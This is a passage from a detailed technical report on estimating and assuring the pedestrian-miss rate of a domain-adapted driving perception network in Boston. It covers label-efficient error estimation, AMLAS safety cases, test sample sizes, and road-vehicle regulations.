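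The classification results were less encouraging for the measures that matter most for safety. MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy but 15.8 points for sensitivity, the share of true cases that the network finds. A pedestrian detector's miss rate is 100% minus its sensitivity, so the estimated miss rate can be far off even when the estimated accuracy is nearly right.

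Li and colleagues also say that MOVAL works best when the labels mean the same thing in both domains and the data come from similar regions and populations. A new scanner in a similar hospital meets both conditions, but a move from Germany to Boston fails the second, and road-marking labels also change meaning. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample and recalibrating it if necessary.

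### Confidence after self-training

The lane and MOVAL studies, like the original tests of ATC, used networks trained only on source data. The company's network may have adapted by training on its own confident predictions, and such training changes the confidence scores that ATC uses.

Suppose 14% of Boston crops fall below the confidence threshold before self-training and only 5% do afterwards. The drop reflects a real improvement if the network has learned to recognise Boston's streets, but confidence may rise just as much if the network has stopped recognising sidewalks, as happened in the DACS experiment with pseudo-labels alone. Resetting the threshold on German crops does not fix this, because self-training can raise confidence more on the Boston images whose pseudo-labels it uses than on the German ones.

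There is little direct evidence on self-trained networks. Rosenfeld and Garg included one self-training method, FixMatch, but reported its results together with those of source-only networks. They reported aligned networks separately, and ATC underestimated the error in 82% of those cases, which shows that adaptation can make estimates less safe. An estimator that worked on the company's source-only network may therefore no longer work after adaptation.

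### What 400 labels add

A small random sample of labelled Boston crops avoids the assumptions about the shift. Suppose people label 400 crops and find that the network got 72 of them wrong, or 18%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

18% ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 18% ± 3.8 points

or 14.2% to 21.8%. This holds for source-only and adapted networks alike, and it would tell the two Bostons apart. The main drawback is its width, which falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it would take 1,600 crops.

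Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, narrows the interval by combining the labelled sample with estimates for the unlabelled images. The company first needs a guess for each crop about whether the network is wrong. It could use the ATC threshold, with a flag of 1 for crops below it and 0 for the rest. The method averages these flags over the unlabelled crops and then adds the average amount by which the flags were wrong on the labelled ones:

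estimate = average flag on unlabelled crops + average of (mistake − flag) on labelled crops

Here "mistake" is 1 if a person finds that the network was wrong and 0 otherwise. Among the 10,000 unlabelled crops, 14% are flagged. Suppose a separate random sample of 400 labelled crops contains 72 mistakes, of which 52 are flagged and 20 are not, because the 20 are school buses that the network misread with high confidence. Suppose 4 correct answers in the sample are also flagged. The average correction is then (20 − 4) / 400 = 4%, so the estimated mistake rate is 14% + 4% = 18%.

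The margin depends on how much the corrections vary from crop to crop. With n labelled and N unlabelled crops,

margin = 1.96 × √(Var(mistake − flag) / n + Var(flag) / N)

The first variance is 24/400 − 0.04² = 0.0584, and the second is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0584/400 + 0.1204/10,000), or about 2.5 points.

| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unlabelled crops, ATC | 14% | none |
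| 400 labelled crops | 18% | 14.2% to 21.8% |
| Both, with prediction-powered inference | 18% | 15.5% to 20.5% |

The company would need about 930 labelled crops to get an interval this narrow from labels alone, so using the unlabelled video has cut the labelling by more than half. The labelled sample has also corrected ATC's error on school buses. With large random samples, the interval is valid even if the flags are poor.

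Poor flags widen the interval. If the flags were unrelated to the network's mistakes, the margin would be about 5 points, wider than if the company ignored them. A refinement multiplies the flags by a weight estimated from the data, and this weight shrinks towards zero when the flags are useless. The method therefore saves the most labels when the company already has a good way of guessing where its network fails.

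Neither interval is valid unless the labelled crops are a random sample of what the car will encounter. Four hundred crops from one drive might show the same school bus twenty times, and the formula would treat those crops as independent. If only 40 of the crops came from night scenes, the margin at night would be about three times the overall margin. Crops taken only from the detector's boxes also leave out every pedestrian it missed, so people have to search whole frames to count misses.

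Searching frames takes longer than naming the object in a crop, but neither requires labelling every pixel. Griffin and colleagues estimated that drawing a box takes seven seconds, and at that rate 400 crops would take less than an hour. The 600 hours are for checking complete segmentation maps, which the company needs only if it wants an error rate for every class of pixel.

### Choosing which images to test on

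Active testing reduces the number of labels needed by labelling more of the test images that are likely to be informative. It then weights the results to correct for this uneven selection.

Suppose the company labels 200 crops with a flag and 200 without. It finds 186 mistakes in the first group and 12 in the second. The raw error rate is 198 out of 400, or 49.5%, which is far too high because half of the sample came from the doubtful 14% of crops. Weighting each group by its share of all crops gives

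0.14 × 93% + 0.86 × 6% = 18.2%

with a margin of about 2.9 points, against 3.8 for an ordinary random sample. The company would do better still by labelling 60 flagged crops and 340 unflagged ones, which would reduce the margin to about 2.4. It already knows that nearly all the flagged answers are wrong, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the crops on which the network seems confident.

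Labelling only the doubtful crops, where each label is most likely to reveal a mistake, would miss the school buses, which are all among the confident ones. Weighting cannot fix this, because it cannot recover a kind of crop that had no chance of selection. Testing on images chosen for training has the same problem. TC-ADA, for example, picks images with rare classes, so a test on them would not show how often the network fails on ordinary streets.

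Active testing also selects test crops to suit one network. The sampling weights remain correct for a later network if the company has recorded every crop's chance of selection, but the margin of error may be much wider because the new network may be unsure about different crops. A simple random sample is less efficient for the first network but more useful for later ones.

### Automatic labels as test labels

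The cheapest option is to let a large pretrained model label the whole test set. The measured error rate depends on how many mistakes that model shares with the company's network. Suppose 5% of the automatic labels are wrong and the network is wrong on 4% of crops. The two disagree on only 1% of crops if the labelling model makes all of the network's mistakes too, and on 9% if they share none. The company could therefore measure an error rate anywhere from 1% to 9% when the true rate is 4%.

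The low figure is a serious possibility when both models started from similar pretraining or when the company's network was trained on the same model's labels. The automatic BDD labels that contained no riders are an extreme case.

In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), people label a small random part of a dataset. The selective labelling method then uses those labels to choose which of the model's labels for the rest to accept, keeping the expected share of errors among them below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The guarantee requires the human labels to come from the same data as the automatic ones, so it does not cover a change of domain, although the method held up in a test with moderately altered brightness. The company would therefore have to calibrate the method on hand-labelled images from Boston, not Germany, for the guarantee to apply.

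A limit of 5% is acceptable for many training sets, but it is at least as large as the error rates the company would be trying to measure. The accepted images are also the ones that are easy for the labelling model. Testing only on these would leave out much of the rain, darkness and unusual traffic in which the network is most likely to fail, so people would still have to label the rest, or at least a random sample of it.

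Automatic labels are safer when used as the guesses in prediction-powered inference. The large model labels all 10,000 crops, and a flag now means it disagrees with the company's network. People then label 400 random crops and correct the estimate for cases where the flag was wrong. If both models call school buses trucks, about 20 of the 400 human labels will show the mistake, and the correction will raise the estimated error rate.

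## What must a safety argument show about the target domain?

With 400 labelled crops, the company could estimate its network's error rate in Boston at 18%, give or take a few points. Whether a car with that network is safe depends on which errors are dangerous and how many of them the rest of the car can compensate for. The company has to establish both in its assurance case before a test result can count as evidence.

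*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000". Evidence is a trustworthy record, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

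AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers the part of the safety case about a machine-learning component. Its six stages deal with scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The 2021 guidance is still on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, and Paterson and colleagues give the current version.

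### From a hazard to a number

An AMLAS case starts from the hazards of the whole car. In the road-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, missing a stop sign could cause a collision. They ask how many misses per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many stop signs a car passes in that distance. They also consider how many video frames show each sign and how far from the sign the car must start braking. From this they derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Because stopping for no reason is dangerous too, they limit false detections to under 1% per frame.

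The company could derive a limit for pedestrians in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car in Boston meets 200 pedestrians on or near its path every 1,000 miles, and the hazard analysis allows the detector to miss one pedestrian every 5,000 miles. The car meets 1,000 pedestrians over that distance, so the detector may miss at most one in 1,000. If the car met twice as many pedestrians per mile, the limit would be one in 2,000, so the requirement itself depends on the target domain.

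For systems with many components, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it.

Developers then turn the requirement into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use a mean average precision of at least 0.90, but warn that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance. Developers would have to show that any detector scoring 0.90 also finds signs in enough frames, raises few enough false alarms and places the signs accurately. This is hard to show because an average can stay high while the detector does badly at one distance.

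### What the data must show

AMLAS has four kinds of requirement for data.

| Property | Meaning | Example for Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the place and equipment of use | Images show the road from the height of the company's own cameras |
| Completeness | The data cover the expected range of conditions | Images include rain at night as well as rain by day |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Boxes cover the whole of a partly hidden pedestrian |
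| Balance | Each class and important feature appears often enough | Images include children and wheelchair users |

The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* allows developers to reuse data from elsewhere if they record why it should transfer. In one of its examples, developers who use data from American hospitals for a British system have to explain how patients, policies and equipment differ. The company could write a similar explanation of why its German images are relevant, and published adaptation results would be a reasonable part of it.

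Pseudo-labels are harder to justify because nobody knows how many are right. People could check a random sample, but the company would still have to argue that the remaining errors were acceptable. AMLAS offers little help because it mainly covers supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues leave unsupervised tasks to future work.

Developers should not have access to the verification data, because they could adjust the model until it handles one difficult image correctly without fixing the general weakness that the image exposed. For an adapted network, this rule has to cover unlabelled images too, because training on pseudo-labels for a Boston frame fits the network to that frame even if no person has labelled it. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the company should set aside whole routes or days of video before adaptation starts.

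The 2021 guidance applied the data requirements to verification data as well as training data. Paterson and colleagues no longer expect verification data to be balanced or complete, and they want a high share of difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. Such a set is good for finding failures, but the company also needs a random or properly weighted sample to measure the miss rate in Boston.

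Mathematical proof also counts as verification under AMLAS. For a neural network, a typical proof shows that small changes to a particular image cannot change the output. Current methods cannot handle many of the large networks used in industry, according to Paterson and colleagues. A stable output is also useful only if it is correct, and checking that requires a label.

### Why mIoU is weak evidence

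With 19 classes, a 10-point fall in the IoU for people lowers mIoU by only about 0.5 points. That is smaller than some of the differences Cheon and colleagues found when they reran older methods, and a gain of 0.6 points in each of the other 18 classes would cancel it out.

The IoU for people is more informative, but it doesn't show how far away the missed people were, whether they were on the road or how long the detector missed them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets requirements that cover these points for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. The requirements apply when SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.

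| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 metres |
| False detections | At most 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Consecutive frames | In 99% of five-frame sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed more than once |
| Position | Within 50 centimetres of the true position |
| Speed | At least 10 frames per second |

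The requirement for consecutive frames matters because detectors with the same miss rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 7% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in five frames running is 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. But if the detector never detects people in dark coats, who make up 7% of pedestrians, it misses 7% of people in all five frames.

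The first detector would come close to meeting the requirement for consecutive frames, with at most one miss in about 96% of sequences. To reach 99%, it would need a frame-level miss rate of about 3.3%. The second would meet the requirement in only 93% of sequences, and its persistent misses would be far more dangerous. Self-training might make such misses more common, because it trains the network to produce the same output for different versions of an image.

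### How many pedestrians must the test include?

For the Boston test, suppose a pedestrian counts as missed if the detector fails to find them in two or more of any five consecutive frames. The company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.

If the true miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent pedestrians without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ. The test must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

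0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The company therefore needs 2,995 pedestrians and no misses. If it expects some misses, it has to plan a larger test.

| Misses allowed | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6,294 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

Planning a test around zero misses is risky even with a good detector. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of detecting 2,995 pedestrians without a miss.

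The company also has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans for 2,995 pedestrians, finds one miss and extends the test to 4,742. Having two ways to pass raises the chance that a detector with a true miss rate of one in 1,000 passes from 5% to 7.6%. If the developers look at the missed pedestrian and retrain the network, they need fresh verification data, because the old set has influenced the model.

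The strict limit is the main reason so much labelling is needed. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians, as SMIRK requires, would take only 42 independent pedestrians with no misses. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the labelling needed when errors are common, but its usual margin of error is unreliable when the sample contains few or no misses.

By comparison, the usual Cityscapes test set has 500 images. If each showed six different pedestrians, the set would contain 3,000 pedestrians, just enough to support one claim, provided the detector missed none of them. Even then, the claim would apply only to similar German streets, by day and without heavy rain.

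### Counting people instead of frames

A camera that records ten frames per second collects 3,000 frames in five minutes. If they all show the same person waiting at a crossing, the company has tested its system on only one pedestrian.

Statisticians often adjust for such repetition with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of observations, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the company tests 300 people on ten separate approaches each, 3,000 approaches in all, and finds no misses.

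| ρ | Effective number | Miss rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 545 | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 | 300 | about 1 in 100 |

With no misses in the data, the company cannot estimate ρ from the test, so the cautious choice is to count each person once. Even different people can be too similar, as a thousand pedestrians filmed at one junction during one storm would provide little evidence about the rest of Boston.

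### Night, rain and everything in between

A random sample can leave too few pedestrians in the conditions that matter most. If 10% of the 2,995 pedestrians appeared at night, the company would have about 300 night-time results. Even with no misses, these would only rule out night-time miss rates of one in 100 or higher, ten times the limit.

If the claim has to hold separately in dry daylight, daytime rain, dry night and night-time rain, the company needs 2,995 pedestrians in each, or 11,980 in all. It doesn't need a higher confidence level to cover the four claims together, because a detector that exceeds the limit in any one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test, and therefore of passing all four.

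Four conditions may still be too few. For the road-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Testing each with 2,995 examples would take over five million examples, so the company would have to argue that some conditions are similar enough to combine. For example, it might claim that light rain by day doesn't affect the detector, but it would need some Boston results to support this.

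The conditions also need precise limits, so that the company tests the same range in which the car will drive. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), a study of automated parking, defines heavy rain as at least 0.77 centimetres an hour and the thickest fog as visibility below 60 metres. An algorithm also refines such limits using results from a simulator. Some of the resulting rules look backwards. If "fog" means visibility in metres, as it does in the paper's list of conditions, one pair of rules allows fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is poorer but forbids it when visibility is better. An engineer would have to check limits like these before putting them in an ODD.

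### The Boston argument

Suppose the company claims that, within its ODD in Boston and in each of the four conditions, the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who are within 50 metres of the car and on or near its path. An AMLAS-style argument would break this claim down roughly as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Do adaptation scores from other cities help? |
|---|---|---|
| One miss in 1,000 is acceptable | Hazard analysis, braking tests, pedestrian counts in Boston | No |
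| The data and training method suit the task | Data checks, development records, internal tests | Yes |
| The verification data represent the ODD | Sampling plan by district, hour and weather; label checks | No |
| The detector meets the limit in each condition | Pedestrians tested and missed in each condition | Only with a further argument |
| The detector will perform as well in the car | Tests on the car's computer, monitoring in service | No |

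The last sub-claim is necessary because the network in the car may differ slightly from the one in the laboratory. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network whose weights must be stored less precisely to run on the car's hardware, which could make it less accurate. They would repeat the verification tests on that hardware.

If the company has only adaptation scores, it has no direct evidence for the fourth sub-claim. It could argue that a method which worked between other pairs of cities will also work from Germany to Boston. This is a claim about cities, so the relevant sample size is the number of cities.

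Suppose labelled tests showed that the method produced a detector that met the limit in each of five other cities, and that Boston is effectively a random choice from the same group of cities. If the method failed in a share f of such cities, the chance of five successes would be (1 − f)⁵, which is 5% when f is 45%. The company could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the method fails in fewer than 45% of cities. Showing at the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 5% would take 59 successes in a row.

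The published evidence is much weaker than five such successes. It consists mostly of average scores, with no test against a limit on missed pedestrians. Results also vary widely between source-target pairs, as in the lidar experiments of Michele and colleagues. Researchers used cities for which labelled data existed rather than choosing them at random.

### Adaptation as a design choice

Adaptation fits more naturally under the second sub-claim. Developers following AMLAS log how they built the model and why they made each important choice. In the road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start from a network trained for an autonomous truck. They reason that the truck's scenes resemble the car's closely enough to speed up training without compromising the safety requirements.

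The company could justify adaptation in the same way, by recording that it had plenty of unlabelled Boston video, that self-training had improved detectors in comparable transfers, and that its own adapted detector did better than the source-only model on a small set of labelled Boston images. If the detector then passed verification in all four conditions, the argument would be as strong as for a detector trained on Boston labels. If it failed, the company would have lost time and money but would not have put an unsafe car on the road.

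This protection weakens if the company tests one network after another on the same verification set. Each attempt gives an unsafe network another chance to pass by luck, and the developers learn a little about the set from every failure.

The adaptation literature can also help with designing the verification tests. It shows that adapted networks have confused riders with pedestrians and sidewalks with roads, and that they can do badly when class frequencies change. AMLAS verification teams are supposed to look for known problems, so the company's team could include in its tests extra cyclists, snow-covered sidewalks and streets that are unusually empty or crowded.

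Schutera (2023), in *A Concept for Deployment and Evaluation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, is more critical of the methods available at the time. Schutera, who worked with the car-parts supplier ZF, found them usually unsuitable for deploying a model in the new domain, and existing measures often inadequate for validating it. The thesis proposes new methods and measures and applies them to moving an object detector from day to night. Even if these work well, the company deploying in Boston would still need to show how often its own detector misses people there.

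### Can the rest of the car make up for the detector?

A reasonable objection is that no single component has to be safe on its own, since a car may also have lidar, radar, a monitor that checks the detector and a human driver. Under AMLAS, developers can set a looser requirement for the detector if other components provide a backup, and they should also take account of human supervision. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for safety at the level of the whole system.

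Using a second sensor could greatly reduce the test data needed for the camera. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 100 and the lidar misses one in ten. If the misses are independent and either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses only one in 1,000. Showing that the camera misses no more than one in 100 would take 299 pedestrians without a miss, instead of the 2,995 needed to show that it misses no more than one in 1,000.

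But sensors often fail in the same conditions. Suppose 2% of encounters happen in heavy snow, where the camera misses 40% of pedestrians and the lidar 60%. The overall miss rates can still be one in 100 and one in ten if both sensors do better in other conditions. Yet the car would miss about one pedestrian in 200, five times the rate calculated for independent sensors. To rule this out, the company would need labelled Boston data from both sensors in the same bad conditions. Testing the joint miss rate directly would again require 2,995 pedestrians.

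The safety argument also depends on how the sensors work together. In SMIRK, the camera network examines only the places where the radar has detected an object, so a miss by either one prevents braking. If one sensor missed 1% of pedestrians and the other independently missed 10%, such a system would miss almost 11%. This arrangement helps prevent false alarms, but the radar can't compensate when the camera misses someone.

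A runtime monitor could slow or stop the car when the detector is likely to be wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns simple rules for when a detector makes mistakes, based on weather, street type, time of day and image contrast. In the paper's tests on driving data, it improved safety more than other monitors while keeping the system available. But it learned these rules from labelled images, so a company without Boston labels would have to assume that the rules from Germany also applied there.

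The monitor's records can also support an assurance case, because they give an error rate for each group of conditions. Salvi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, but their margin is zero when the detector has made no mistakes. If the detector caught all 100 pedestrians in a night-time sample, their formula would put the miss rate at 0% with no uncertainty, while an exact calculation would rule out only rates above about 3%.

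Human supervision reduces the risk from some failures more than others. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could usually brake if SMIRK missed a pedestrian, but couldn't counteract the braking if SMIRK detected a pedestrian who wasn't there. People also tend to trust automation too much and stop paying attention, so developers using AMLAS have to consider this when they rely on a driver.

The greatest benefit of supervised driving for the company may be the evidence it produces. At 200 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, its cars would meet 2,995 pedestrians in about 15,000 miles, with a trained driver ready to take over. The company would still have to pay people to search the recordings for pedestrians the detector missed, because the driver may have no reason to intervene when a pedestrian stays on the kerb. The results would also need to cover night and rain before they could support removing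 the driver in those conditions.

### Keeping the claim within the tested domain

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, with the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS called for at the time. Its claim is narrow, covering only a deliberately small ODD in one simulator. They state that SMIRK must never be used in a real vehicle, and they warn that simulated training data are especially limited in their examples of non-pedestrians.

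The case also covers inputs outside the tested range. A "safety cage" rejects camera input that doesn't resemble the training data, to prevent braking for objects the network has mistaken for people. This can create another risk, because the cage might also reject an unusual pedestrian.

A newer safety case has similar limits. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a case for SimLingo, which drives from camera images and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the stated context for that claim is a simulator called CARLA.

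The company could limit its claim in the same way and begin with dry daylight in a few Boston districts. It would then need 2,995 independent pedestrians for its first claim instead of 11,980 for all four conditions, provided the detector missed none. Meanwhile, the company could adapt the network to unlabelled night and rain video to prepare it for a wider ODD. It would add each condition to the claim only after testing the detector on labelled pedestrians in that condition.

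## What do road-vehicle standards and regulators accept as evidence?

In the United States, no federal authority would approve the company's assurance case before its cars drove in Boston. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview from Inside Global Tech, reports that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. In Germany or Japan, an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale. What the company must prove therefore depends on the country, although regulators increasingly want the same kind of document, a safety case much like the one developers write under AMLAS.

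### Voluntary standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera and a neural network can work as designed and still miss a person in heavy snow. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown.

People can search unlabelled Boston video for things that German streets lack, starting with the frames that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to Boston. Once they notice school buses, for example, those become a known scenario. But to show that the detector handles them safely, someone has to label the school buses and check the detector's output against the labels.

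ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. As under AMLAS, developers set requirements for their datasets, including that the data represent the conditions of use and that test data be independent of training data. Without labels, the company could check where and when it recorded its images, but not whether they include enough children.

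Two other documents apply to the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of cars that drive themselves at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, or Level 4, where nobody has to. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, including machine learning.

None of the four sets a minimum number of labelled local images or a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. Developers must choose and defend these figures themselves. A company could probably follow all four and still train with UDA, but an assessor would ask how the company knew the detector's miss rate in Boston.

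### The UN rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for driverless cars (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions based on the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in countries that apply it, which Inside Global Tech expects to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a group of countries, including the United States and China, that each decide whether to make it national law.

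The binding version has not taken effect. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It becomes law after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

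The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD). Regulators audit the manufacturer's list of scenarios to see whether it covers the reasonably foreseeable conditions in that domain. They expect evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

Neither Inside Global Tech's overview nor the outline of the draft in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, mentions labels or domain adaptation. So it seems the company could train its network in any way it liked, as long as it could prove that the car was safe within its operational design domain (ODD).

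Regulators have not yet settled how much evidence is enough. In October 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A separate document will give guidance on evidence. It may be adopted in March 2027, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

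### European tests and their built-in answers

Under a binding EU rule, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers have been able to get approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), prepares the way for lifting that limit for one use, automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

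The new valet parking tests are simple and physical. The manufacturer states the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user the car can detect. Testers place an object of that size in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just past the bottom of a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. In other tests, something crosses the car's path or moves towards it. The manufacturer picks the scenarios that suit its ODD, but the approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand more scenarios.

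The testers in such a test know where they put the object, so no one has to label images. A simulator records the position of every pedestrian it draws. On public roads, a safety driver's intervention or a later review of the recording can show what the car missed. Regulators seldom talk about labels, but all three kinds of test provide correct answers to judge the car against, which a UDA method running on unlabelled Boston video does not.

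The physical tests check basic functions and can't measure a low miss rate. Even if the eight placements were independent trials, eight successful stops would rule out only miss rates above about 31%. Regulators therefore need the safety case to cover all untested conditions.

EU approval also leaves member states free to regulate where and how automated vehicles operate in traffic. A car approved on evidence from one country may still need local permission in another.

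### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act sets this aim for the vehicle as a whole and leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later rules. In 2025 the government planned to offer permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

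China has moved faster towards detailed requirements. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, it published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

US federal policy is moving towards fewer rules. In June 2026 NHTSA published 14 final rules that remove obsolete text from the federal safety standards (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026). NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing methods. Manufacturers can comment until July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

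American law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable, which is one obstacle to adopting the UN rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, supported the UN text but told NHTSA that the "competent and careful human driver" has no defined baseline. It wants performance measures and acceptance criteria for specific scenarios.

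Researchers at the US standards institute NIST have worked on a criterion of this kind. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ask whether a car recognises a stop sign from far enough away to stop in time. They use

stopping distance in metres = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). With f = 0.1, the low end of their range for wet or icy roads, the formula gives 107 metres.

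A detector that recognises stop signs from 60 metres would therefore be good enough in the rain but dangerous on ice. If Boston's roads are icy more often than those where the company developed its detector, the requirement is stricter in Boston, even if the detector performs equally well in both places.

Vassilev and colleagues count a stop sign as recognised when the average confidence of five networks passes a threshold. The researchers know that the scene contains a stop sign, so high confidence means confidence in the right answer. Their criterion comes from research, is not a legal requirement, and doesn't count false alarms. Most of the experiments used a simulator, in which poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, impaired recognition most. The researchers consider simulated data alone insufficient for training in high-risk settings, and they checked their findings qualitatively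 with recordings from a real test vehicle.

States can require more than the federal government does. Under rules from 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment. Applicants for deployment had to describe the vehicle's operational design domain and report their testing there, including the miles driven. In 2025 the department proposed adding a safety case and minimum test mileage at each stage. Miles driven in the operational design domain are evidence from the target domain, but someone would still have to search the recordings for pedestrians the system missed.

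### Do the AI Act's data rules reach cars?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring data from the operating area. Under Article 10, the data used to train, tune and test a high-risk system must reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The article lists labelling among the steps developers must manage properly, but does not require labels for every dataset.

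If the rule applied directly to the company's detector in a European city such as Lisbon, the company would find it hard to defend using only German images as test data. Unlabelled Lisbon video might help satisfy the rule for training data. The company would find it harder to argue that unlabelled video satisfied the rule for testing data, because the Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently.

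The rule does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2 exempts AI systems from most of the Act if they are in products covered by certain older laws, including the laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. But Articles 107 and 109 amend those two laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

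The geographical rule could therefore be extended to cars through a future amendment to Regulation 2022/1426 or a similar text. The tests the Commission added for valet parking assess the car's behaviour and set no conditions on where its training images come from.

Some governments want vehicle rules to cover data more directly. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an "AI Management System" covering the life cycle of their data as well as model development, testing and later changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal would regulate how companies organise their work and avoid separate technical tests for each AI product. A manufacturer would presumably have to document how it adapted its network, including where the pseudo-labels came from.

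### How regulators judge a simulator

Like UDA, simulation lets a manufacturer learn about situations for which it has little or no labelled real data. Regulators accept simulation results only if the manufacturer first shows that the simulator is trustworthy for the purpose. According to its recitals, EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets criteria for judging "validation results from virtual toolchains". UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a human driver, has an annex on the subject. Both texts are on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

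This credibility assessment covers five properties of a simulator: what it can reproduce, how accurately it does so, whether its code and data are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the system and ODD in question. The central step is comparing the simulator's output with physical tests.

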